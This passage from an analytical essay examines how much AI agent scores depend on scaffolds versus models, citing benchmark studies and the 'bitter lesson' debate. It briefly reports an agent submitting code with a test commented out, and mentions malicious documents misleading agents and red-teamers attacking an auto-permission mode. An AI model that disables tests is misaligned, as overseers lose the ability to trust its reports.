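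Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, offers a counterexample from chess. Leela, a program that learned the game by playing it on a huge scale, relied on a large neural network. The team behind a rival program, Stockfish, trained a network hundreds of times smaller, put it inside their conventional search program, and beat Leela. A small model with better surrounding software had substituted for a large model. Breunig sees this as a rejection of scaling, but it doesn't contradict Sutton much, because Sutton's own chess example was also a victory for search. Stockfish is better evidence against the simpler belief that the largest model always wins. It also gave up generality entirely, since its search program can only play chess.

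Search scaffolds are less likely to reach a plateau because they use more computation, but they may still be temporary because a model can learn to do similar work internally. This happened to the systems that spent extra computation by calling GPT-4o repeatedly, which reasoning models replaced. Sutton would presumably approve, since he argued that methods, not researchers, should find the solutions.

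For designers, the useful distinction is between kinds of components. In a 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer, Sengottuvelu separated the parts of an agent that help it use greater intelligence from those that only compensate for limitations that may disappear. Sengottuvelu had written a program of the second kind, Jsonformer, which forced models to produce valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) at a time when they were, in Sengottuvelu's words, "too stupid to output JSON". A shell is of the first kind, since it contains no solution to any task and a better model can do more with it.

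### Scaffolding as a lasting source of capability

Engineers who write about "harness engineering" tend to start from the failures they see in daily work. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani rejects the advice to "just wait for GPT-6" and argues that harnesses account for most of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do. Osmani recommends turning every observed mistake into a permanent rule so that the agent stops repeating old errors. For example, if an agent submits code with a test commented out, the developer adds an instruction against it, an automatic check for disabled tests, and a line in the reviewing subagent's prompt. Osmani agrees that a developer should delete a rule once a better model makes it redundant. Osmani and Brown mainly disagree about whether to do this work in the meantime and how often new failures will replace the old ones.

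OpenAI, where Brown works, has also promoted this approach. *Harness engineering* (2026), by OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo, describes a team that spent five months building a software product with no hand-written code. Codex wrote all of the code, including the tests, as well as the documentation, in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. The team had no hand-written version to compare it with, so the estimate is rough. In a conference talk, Lopopolo said the harness's main purpose is to give the agent the right context at the right moment. A first prompt that contains every rule can overwhelm the agent, and context compaction may remove early instructions during a long run. Test failures and review comments can repeat a requirement when it becomes relevant.

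Much of this context is local knowledge, such as how one company wants its code organised and which shortcuts it will tolerate. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site, describes harnesses as an attempt to make explicit what experienced human developers contribute. A future model might write excellent code and still lack the information that a particular customer depends on an undocumented feature. The need for local knowledge is a stronger reason to expect scaffolds to last than any current weakness in the models, because general training won't supply facts that exist only inside one organisation.

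Supporters also point to what AI companies build for themselves. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) reports that leaked source code showed Claude Code to be a complex system with orchestration, reasoning loops and persistent memory, not a thin wrapper around a model. This is a problem for the first view, since Martin reports that the bitter lesson strongly influenced Claude Code's lead developer. But a product's size is weak evidence about capability. A commercial scaffold must also manage sessions, display results and handle permissions. On bug repair, mini-SWE-agent, which has 100 lines of code, scores in the same range as far larger scaffolds.

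An engineer at Anthropic makes a better argument that scaffolds will remain useful, in an account of building whole applications with Claude. The engineer agrees that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. One component was an evaluator, a separate agent that tried out the finished application and reported faults. As the model improved, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model could now do reliably, but it still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. The engineer concludes that the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to more ambitious work.

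Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, partly for economic reasons. They think companies will spend more computation on optimising scaffolds, and that scaffolds will combine many models to carry out longer tasks. They also suggest that a developer could improve a model and its scaffold together. For example, Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which outside companies can't easily copy. Such training would tie the model to its scaffold instead of making the scaffold unnecessary. They present this as speculation. Their data cover too little time to show a trend, and they allow that the field may soon converge on the best available designs, which would slow progress in scaffolds.

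### Parts that a model cannot absorb

Some parts of a scaffold have to stay outside the model whatever it learns, and permissions are the clearest example. In Codex, according to the newsletter rickhigh, the server pauses while the application asks a person whether the agent may write a file. Training can teach a model to ask first, but that habit fails when the model misjudges the situation or a malicious document misleads it. The server can withhold file access even then. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, protects against the same failures.

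Better models can still reduce how often people have to intervene. The Claude Code developers told Willison that they used to read every permission request closely and now rely on an automatic mode. They still want assurance that dangerous actions won't get through, so they hired outside testers to attack that mode with malicious inputs.

Access to outside data can't move into the weights either. Brown gives the example of a person's date of birth. If a model without web access hasn't learned the date, reasoning for longer will produce only an educated guess. The same applies to this morning's orders or the current contents of a codebase. Brown also makes an exception for an organisation's own data, which a developer can collect now and use again to specialise later models.

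These points show that some scaffold will always be necessary, but not that it must be elaborate. A generic search tool or database connection may be enough to supply the data, and a capable model can decide how to use it. Permissions may even lower a benchmark score by blocking an action that would have worked. Brown could accept the whole argument and still expect most control logic to disappear. The claim that scaffolds will continue to add capability depends more on whether there will still be tasks just beyond what models can do alone.

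### Whose intelligence does the score measure?

The third view concerns what a high score means, and it would matter even if scaffolds never became obsolete. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a high score that comes from knowledge supplied in advance is poor evidence of intelligence.

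Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. In the latest benchmark, the system has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies Chollet's argument to scaffolds. Suppose a designer spends a week working out how a game functions and writes the strategy into a scaffold. A model that follows the strategy may then finish the game quickly, but the designer did much of the learning, and the score doesn't include that week. A game with different rules would take the designer another week. As an extreme example, the Foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

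The Foundation wants to know how a system handles problems it was not specifically designed or trained for, and it believes that a future general intelligence will not need task-specific help from outside. Sutton similarly ends his essay by preferring agents that can make discoveries over agents that contain the discoveries people have already made. The Foundation still considers scaffold research economically valuable. Like Brown and McAteer, it expects the most general ideas to end up inside commercial models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a technique outside researchers used with GPT-3 and, in the Foundation's account, eventually led to OpenAI's o1.

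One reply is that people use tools and notes too, and nobody doubts an accountant's intelligence for using a spreadsheet. The Foundation compares AI systems with a person who walks into a test centre and plays without outside tools. That comparison is fair for these games, but it is an unusual way to judge someone's ability to work. The reply is convincing for a general scaffold, which is like a blank notebook that contains nothing about the task and leaves the user to decide what to write. It is much less convincing for a scaffold that resembles a notebook in which somebody else has already written the solution. The Foundation is stricter, arguing that even the choice of tools can pass on a designer's understanding of the games. That concern is reasonable when the designer has seen similar games, but weaker for a shell that a developer supplies for every task.

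A second reply is that a model may build its own scaffold. If it identifies the need for a tool when given a new problem and writes one, the model has done the design work. Rodionov's agent can already write specialised tools for itself during a run. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the models that wrote the scaffolds deserve most of the credit, not the small model that ran inside them. Chollet's definition measures efficiency, so a fair assessment under it would also count the examples and attempts that a builder used.

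Training can also build a designer's intelligence into a model. A company could generate thousands of games that resemble the benchmark and train a model on them, and the high score would again owe much to preparation. The Foundation treats such training as the same kind of overfitting as a hand-built scaffold. So the important distinction is between preparation for a particular task and the ability to manage without it, and both the model and the scaffold can contain such preparation. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice. The Foundation gives models no tools in its official tests, but it acknowledges that a company may be running its own tools behind the interface that testers use.

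### What the disagreement depends on

Osmani claims that harnesses explain most of the gap in performance, which can be true only if scaffold gains are large compared with the differences between models. Brown's position is also compatible with large gains, since a temporary fix can be very useful while it lasts. Gains should be measured against a minimal scaffold, because nobody disputes that a model needs some way to act.

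Brown predicts that the gain from a given scaffold will shrink as models improve. The Anthropic engineer can agree and still expect scaffolds to remain valuable, because people will use them on harder tasks. In the notation used earlier, Brown's prediction concerns S(m, h, t) − S(m, h₀, t) as m improves and t stays the same, whereas the engineer allows t to get harder as m improves. A falling gain on an old benchmark therefore supports Brown's prediction without refuting the engineer's. A better test of the engineer's prediction would be to choose new tasks for each generation of models, such as tasks the model solves about half the time with a minimal scaffold, and measure whether the gain on those tasks falls too.

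**Transfer.** If a scaffold mainly carries its designer's knowledge of a task, its gain should largely disappear on tasks the designer never saw. A gain that persists on those tasks would suggest that the scaffold helps the model use abilities it already has. Poor transfer wouldn't bother Osmani or Lopopolo much, because a company that wants reliable work on one codebase doesn't need its rules to help anywhere else. It would matter a lot to anyone who treats the scaffolded score as a measure of general ability. Scaffolds can also transfer poorly between models. The Claude Code team found that instructions that suited older models began to constrain newer ones.

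**Price.** Building a scaffold takes engineering time, and running it can multiply the cost of each task. Anthropic's application-building harness cost more than 20 times as much to run as a single agent, although the game the single agent built didn't work. A scaffold also has to stay useful long enough to repay its cost. Suppose one costs $60,000 to build and saves $20,000 a month after running costs. It breaks even after three months, so a company loses money if a new model makes it redundant after two. Brown expects scaffolds to have short lifetimes like that. Gundlach and colleagues expect companies to keep spending more on scaffolds, which would make sense only if the gains last long enough to cover the cost.

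## How much of a score comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

Measurements of the scaffold's effect range from almost nothing to a near doubling of the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.7% of the variation in its results to the model and only 0.3% to the scaffold. The findings differ mostly because the researchers compared different models, scaffolds and tasks, and calculated the shares of variation differently.

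### The same model and scaffold in two tests

In each of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks, a system receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The benchmark is part of HAL, a public leaderboard that Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) launched in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks.

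Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the HAL team at Princeton wrote for the benchmark. In December 2025 the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, or 95% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's effect can only be measured from the uncorrected scores, which differ by 36 points, or 16 tasks. Each score comes from a single run, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

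In February 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no gain in time horizon over ReAct, a minimal loop. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. To check whether any difference could be due to chance, METR used bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from its results and recalculating the time horizons for each. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of samples. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct, with subagents that advise, propose actions and rate the proposals.

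These percentages are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was there to reply. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation for the results, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

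The two tests used different tasks and different reference scaffolds, and CORE-Agent may have suited Opus 4.5 badly. The Princeton team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which worked well for less capable models, may hold back stronger ones. It also suggests that Anthropic's 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code. METR's result slightly favours the first explanation, because a model tuned to Claude Code should also do better there than in a plain loop. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code (42%) than in CORE-Agent (51%).

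### Average effects and interactions

Suppose that researchers test a weak and a strong model, each with a plain and a rich scaffold, and get these invented scores:

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Strong model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The average model effect is 65 − 35 = 30 points, and the average scaffold effect is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The rich scaffold adds 30 points to the weak model but only 10 to the strong one. The difference between those gains, 20 points, is the interaction.

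Many studies report shares of variance instead of points. The overall average here is 50. The two models average 15 points above and below it, and the two scaffolds average 10 points above and below it. If the two effects simply added up, the weak model with the plain scaffold would score 50 − 15 − 10 = 25. It scores 20, and the 5-point difference is the interaction, which also shifts each of the other three scores by 5 points. Squaring these distances and adding them over the four scores gives 900 for the model, 400 for the scaffold and 100 for the interaction, or shares of 64%, 29% and 7%.

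Replacing the weak model with one that scores 50 and 70 lowers the average model effect to 5 points, the average scaffold effect to 15 and the interaction to 10. But the scaffold's share of the variation rises from 29% to 82%, and the model's falls to 9%, because the two models' scores are now closer together.

Changing the reference scaffold can shift the shares in the opposite direction. If a better plain scaffold gave the original two models scores of 45 and 68, the model's share would be 97%.

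In the four CORE-Bench scores for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 58% of the variation. Opus 4.5 scores far higher than Opus 4.1 in Claude Code but lower in CORE-Agent. The models differ by 13 points when averaged over the two scaffolds, and the scaffolds also differ by 13 points when averaged over the two models. Neither average would be a good guide to what happens when someone switches only the model or only the scaffold.

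### How similar the models are

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for scaffolds in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that when models are comparably capable, scores on long tasks often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 bug repairs, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by at most 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times that across models.

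Zhang and colleagues chose those three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close together, so the choice of model was likely to have only a small effect. The result is useful to a company choosing between leading models, but it provides little evidence about substitution, because testing that requires one model to be clearly weaker. They also count six reversals in the models' ranking between scaffolds, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, or one result out of 200.

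*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a similar result. Switching the scaffold around a model called HY4 added 11.0 points, while replacing HY4 Flash with HY4 in one of those scaffolds added 5.1. If the two models had differed more in capability, changing the model could easily have added more points than changing the scaffold.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached the opposite conclusion after more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, using their Corral test environments. In their analysis, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. They estimated reasoning ability from separate test questions in each domain, so the 41.4% isn't simply the effect of swapping one model for another.

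Ríos-García and colleagues' design favoured attributing more of the score to the model. They compared three models that differ widely in ability, GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, but only two scaffolds, both simple: ReAct and a loop with structured tool calls. The small scaffold share shows that the choice between two simple loops hardly matters, but it can't support their broader claim that scaffold engineering alone won't repair the systems' poor reasoning. Better evidence for that claim comes from a second experiment, in which they inserted steps from earlier successful runs into the prompt. In the domains that demanded the most reasoning, this helped only when the prompt contained nearly the whole solution.

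The effect of model choice is easiest to see within a single set of results. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and recovering interrupted work. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B they differed by 39.2. Applying the method from the two-by-two example to the published averages gives these shares:

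| Models included | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction and noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71 | 11 | 17 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 28 | 41 |

Qwen scored very badly in two scaffolds, and removing it more than halves the value in the last column. The model's share remains high mainly because Gemma scores about 10 points below the others. If Gemma is removed too, the remaining eight models have similar averages, and the scaffold matters about as much as the model. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the last column includes both random variation and the interaction between model and scaffold.

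*MedicalHarness* shows a similar reversal on questions about long patient histories. Across all five models, scores varied less between scaffolds than between models, with a scaffold-to-model variance ratio of 0.64. Among three of those models, scores varied more between scaffolds, with a ratio of 1.45.

### Weak and broken scaffolds

A large scaffold gain can also mean the reference scaffold was bad. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug repairs, the HAL team ran models in both SWE-agent and its own generalist scaffold. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points.

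These gaps probably come more from the generalist's weaknesses than from SWE-agent's special commands. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent reached a similar score (67.6%) on the full SWE-bench Verified with an older model, Claude 4 Opus, although the sets of tasks differ. The HAL generalist, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, seems to have been a poor fit for bug repair.

The least capable scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment had no retries, context compaction or checks. Leaving it out reduces the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance from 7.8 to about 3.3. The scaffold still accounts for more variance than the model, so including a weak scaffold explains only part of the result.

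Averaged over the eight closely matched models in *Harness-Bench*, six of the seven scaffolds score within 1.5 points of one another, and the seventh, Nanobot, scores about 3 points below the lowest of them. Qwen scored very low in another scaffold, Goose, partly because it called tools that Goose didn't provide. It made 69 such calls in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, nearly all attempts to read a file. Other models in Goose read text files through the shell. A product team would need to fix that fault, but the 39-point gap it contributed to doesn't mean that a good scaffold adds 39 points to an adequate one.

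*MedicalHarness* separates failures to answer from differences in answer quality. On two of its four kinds of task, it compares how often each scaffold produced an answer with how good the answers were on questions that every scaffold answered. In eight of ten cases, scores on the shared questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the proportion of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. In one scaffold, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Much of the scaffold effect therefore depended on whether the system finished and delivered an answer.

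Faults in a scaffold can also inflate a score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the worked examples in an official scaffold for τ-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, overlapped with the benchmark's test set. Part of the scaffold's apparent gain could therefore have come from showing the model the answers.

### Scaffolds used on only one benchmark

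Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL results for 18 models on eight benchmarks. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variance in scores, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold to this analysis improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

Most HAL scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so a scaffold could seem effective only because its benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this error by accounting for the benchmark first, but their comparison still favors scaffolds. A scaffold used on one benchmark gets an estimate specific to that benchmark, while each model gets a single estimate for all eight. If a model is good at coding and poor at browsing the web, its estimate fits neither skill, and the difference becomes unexplained variation.

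Accounting for cost may also reduce the model's share, because stronger models tend to cost more per token. The analysis measures what explains performance at a given price, not performance regardless of price. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL data with a method that allows models and scaffolds to do better on some benchmarks than on others. They found a probability of about 50% that scores vary more between models than between scaffolds. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate the scaffold effect precisely. They found a higher probability, 84%, that the choice of scaffold affects which tasks a system solves more than the choice of model does. Changing the scaffold can therefore make a system solve some new tasks and fail some it used to solve, with almost no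 change in its average score.

Their results also show that how stable the rankings look on a benchmark can depend on which models are compared. Of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard had the most consistent model rankings across scaffolds in an analysis of 34 model configurations of very different ability. But when the Princeton team compared four Claude models in CORE-Agent and Claude Code, four of the six pairs changed order.

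### Ceilings and pass/fail results

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on 642 software tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in individual pass/fail results, as opposed to average scores, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Differences between tasks explained 32%, and none of these factors explained the remaining 65%, which includes chance differences between runs. Even a scaffold that raised the chance of success on every task from 50% to 70% would explain only about 4% of the variance.

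The comparison with the other studies is fairer without the variation from tasks and the unexplained variation. Of what remains, the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%. That 9% is close to the scaffold's 11% share in *Harness-Bench* with all ten models. In *MedicalHarness*, which ran five models in five scaffolds three times each, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The three studies agree fairly well once the shares have similar denominators. When every model runs in every scaffold and the models differ clearly in ability, the scaffold's average effect accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and the interaction accounts for at least as much.

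High scores also left little room for improvement in Dan and colleagues' test. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95% and 98% of the tasks in every scaffold. The weakest model, Inkling, solved between 84.1% (in Pi) and 91.6% (in OpenCode). On the 51 tasks they classed as hard, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of about 22 points, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold. The high overall scores therefore hid a large scaffold effect for Inkling, but probably not for all three models.

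*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found mostly small differences in accuracy between scaffolds, and only the largest was distinguishable from zero. The scaffolds did differ in cost and speed.

### Spending limits

Scaffolds can also differ in how much computation they use, and a scaffold that makes ten attempts has an advantage over one that makes a single attempt. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price, METR gave each scaffold it compared the same number of tokens, and Zhang and colleagues limited every run to 50 steps. Yao and colleagues capped runs at 150 turns but let the cost of each turn vary, so some of the differences they found may reflect extra spending. However, more spending often did not raise scores in their data. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold cost almost three times as much as the OpenClaw scaffold and scored lower.

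A strict limit can distort the comparison too, because a slow scaffold may fail on tasks it would have finished with more time. In *DeltaScience*, excluding the runs that timed out reduced the scaffold gain from 11.0 points to 8.6. Researchers could address both problems by testing each combination at several spending levels and plotting the scores.

### An experiment to settle the question

Zhang and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, running two models in two scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same time limits and grading. They say their thesis would be false if such an experiment, with comparable models and long tasks, found more variance across models than across scaffolds. But the result depends largely on which models count as "comparable", and they acknowledge that the leaderboards used to judge comparability themselves depend on scaffolds.

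Fixing the distance between the models in advance would be better. Researchers could use as a unit the average improvement from the previous flagship model to the current one across several developers. A scaffold gain of 6 points would then count as large if a new generation of models typically adds 5 points on the same tasks, and small if it adds 20.

Each model should run in a minimal scaffold, several general scaffolds and several task-specific ones. Every scaffold should also run on every family of tasks, including those it wasn't designed for, so that its effect can be separated from the benchmark's. Before the main test, researchers should check that each model can call the tools and submit an answer in each scaffold. They should choose tasks that the models solve about 20% to 80% of the time with the minimal scaffold, and publish the gains in points as well as shares.

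If one run of each task can detect a difference of about 5 points, as in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the experiment would need about three runs of each task to detect a 3-point difference, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

*MedicalHarness* comes closest to this design among the studies above, but it covers only medical tasks and mid-sized open-weight models. A broader version could test Osmani's claim that scaffolds explain most of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do. The claim would be strongly supported if the better general scaffolds raised scores as much as a new generation of models does on most kinds of task. If task-specific scaffolds alone raised scores that much, and only on the tasks they were built for, a better scaffold could replace a better model only in narrow areas.

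## Whether scaffolds help less as models get stronger

Noam Brown's advice not to spend six months on a scaffold assumes that new models will soon make it redundant. Results on bug repair mostly support that assumption, because elaborate scaffolds have added less to the score as models have improved. On longer and less familiar tasks, though, some elaborate scaffolds have helped only the strongest models tested.

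### Smaller gains on bug repair

Hu and colleagues compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that ran the same model in different scaffolds. The first row below shows the score with mini-SWE-agent, the minimal loop. The other rows show how many points more elaborate scaffolds added, including one that the leaderboard lists as "Tools".

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
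|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (% solved) | 52.8 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | |
| Tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

OpenHands' advantage fell by more than half from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, partly because the newer model left fewer tasks unsolved. The OpenHands gain equals 29% of the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed in the minimal loop, and 16% of those that Claude 4 Sonnet had failed. By the same measure, the Tools gain barely changed between the two Sonnets (22% and 21%) and dropped to 17% with Opus. The scaffolds became less useful, but this decline was smaller than the drop in raw points.

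SWE-bench Verified can no longer show much about current models. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent solved 97% of it, so no scaffold could add more than 3 points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warns of growing contamination, the presence of benchmark material in training data. A model that remembers a fix needs no help finding the bug, so contamination could shrink the gain from a scaffold even if the model had become no better at working alone.

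OpenAI recommends a newer set of repair tasks, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen models of increasing strength on 300 of its 731 tasks, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. If the smallest difference that one run of 445 tasks can detect is about 5 points, as in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the smallest for a run of 300 is about 6, so chance could explain the whole decline. In OpenCode, the strongest model made 72 tool calls per task and the weakest made 40, in about the same number of steps, so if the strongest model did gain less, it wasn't because it ignored the extra tools.

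A scaffold that no longer raises a model's score may also still save money. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a coding scaffold with parts they could switch on and off. They ran it with three sizes of Nemotron-3, from 30 billion to 550 billion parameters, and with a Mistral model, on SWE-bench Verified and a set of command-line tasks. An explicit plan kept the weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, so they solved more tasks at a higher cost. The stronger models attempted an edit even without the plan, and for them it mainly cut out redundant checks afterwards, which saved money and hardly changed accuracy.

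File and search tools followed a similar pattern. They helped models that were bad at using a shell, while models that used it well did fine with the shell alone and cost much less to run. Context management, by contrast, helped mostly by preventing runs from ending when the context window filled up, and its value depended on how much text Fan and colleagues let the model read at once, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Better judgement doesn't enlarge the window, so a strong model on a long task may need context management as much as a weak one does.

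### Ramp's comparison of native and generic scaffolds

Ramp, a financial software company, tested recent coding models in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a shell. The blogger micjm reanalysed the results in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of tasks in its maker's scaffold and 73.0% in the generic one. Claude Opus 5.5 did better in the generic scaffold, solving 71.2% against 67.8%. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each scored 9.8 percentage points lower in the generic one, and Grok 4.7 scored 9.0 points lower.

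Across 13 models, micjm found that those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less. The index accounted for about 30% of the variation in the losses. The p-value was 0.051, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in twenty if model strength had no effect. Some of the pattern may come from differences between companies. The two strong models named above are Anthropic's, and the two that lost most are OpenAI's, so a better native scaffold at OpenAI would produce the same contrast. Terra and another model, Muse Wonder, score almost the same on the index (42 and 41), but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. The results also come from a single company, Ramp, which published the test on its own site.

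A near-zero average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one called deepagents. The neutral scaffold scored 1.25 points higher overall, well within the margin of error. But Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks in existing codebases and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the result needs to be repeated on new tasks. Still, it shows why the small average differences for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't prove that the scaffold had no effect on them.

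### Larger gains for stronger models

Hu and colleagues found a different pattern when they repeated their comparison on two other kinds of work. On 70 of the ProgramBench tasks, in which the system rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code, only the latest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in the minimal loop. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks that require a system to work out a goal, find what it needs in a codebase and design its own procedure. OpenCode's advantage on these tasks began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. Both samples are small, so a single GitTaskBench task changes the score by almost 2 points.

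The results on all 200 ProgramBench tasks are firmer. OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The points aren't strictly comparable, because a ProgramBench score is the share of tests passed, while each bug repair on SWE-bench Pro either succeeds or fails. But the models and the two scaffolds were the same on both benchmarks, so the kind of task evidently mattered a great deal.

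Starace tested the question more directly, using GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and design before collecting the data. One hypothesis was that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models.

Five models answered 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, was a plain loop. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, split the work among three roles, with the rater reviewing progress and able to call for revisions. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in points, between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

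| Model | Gap, Level 1 | Gap, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater minus ReAct, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | +28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Among the Claude models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, the gap shrinks at Level 1, as Starace had predicted. At Level 2 it doesn't, and Opus gains the most from the three-role scaffold, going from 56% to 84%. However, a gap can also be large because a scaffold lowered a model's score. Haiku, the weakest model, has a large gap at Level 1 mainly because its score collapsed to about 23% in the scaffold with a separate planning phase.

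The 28 points are hard to interpret, partly because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two had search and an editor but no browser. Starace therefore considers the comparison between those two the only clean test of structure. In a statistical model covering both levels, Opus's odds of success were about 3.3 times as high with one of them as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with the other. Two quite different structures with the same tools gave nearly the same benefit, so the tools may account for most of it.

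An error in Anthropic's interface also ended many attempts by the Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. The table leaves those attempts out. Counting them as failures cuts Opus's gain at Level 2 from 28 points to 14, and the true figure is probably between the two.

Starace had planned to enable the models' extended reasoning but ran every model without it to control costs. A reasoning model can draw up and check a plan before it acts, much as the planner and rater do, so Opus might have gained far less with its reasoning on. The experiment shows that a stronger model can gain as much as a weaker one under the same restrictions, but it is weak evidence of how much Opus 4.7 would gain as people normally use it. Hu and colleagues also ran their models in non-thinking mode, so the same doubt applies to the ProgramBench gains.

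### A threshold that moves with the task

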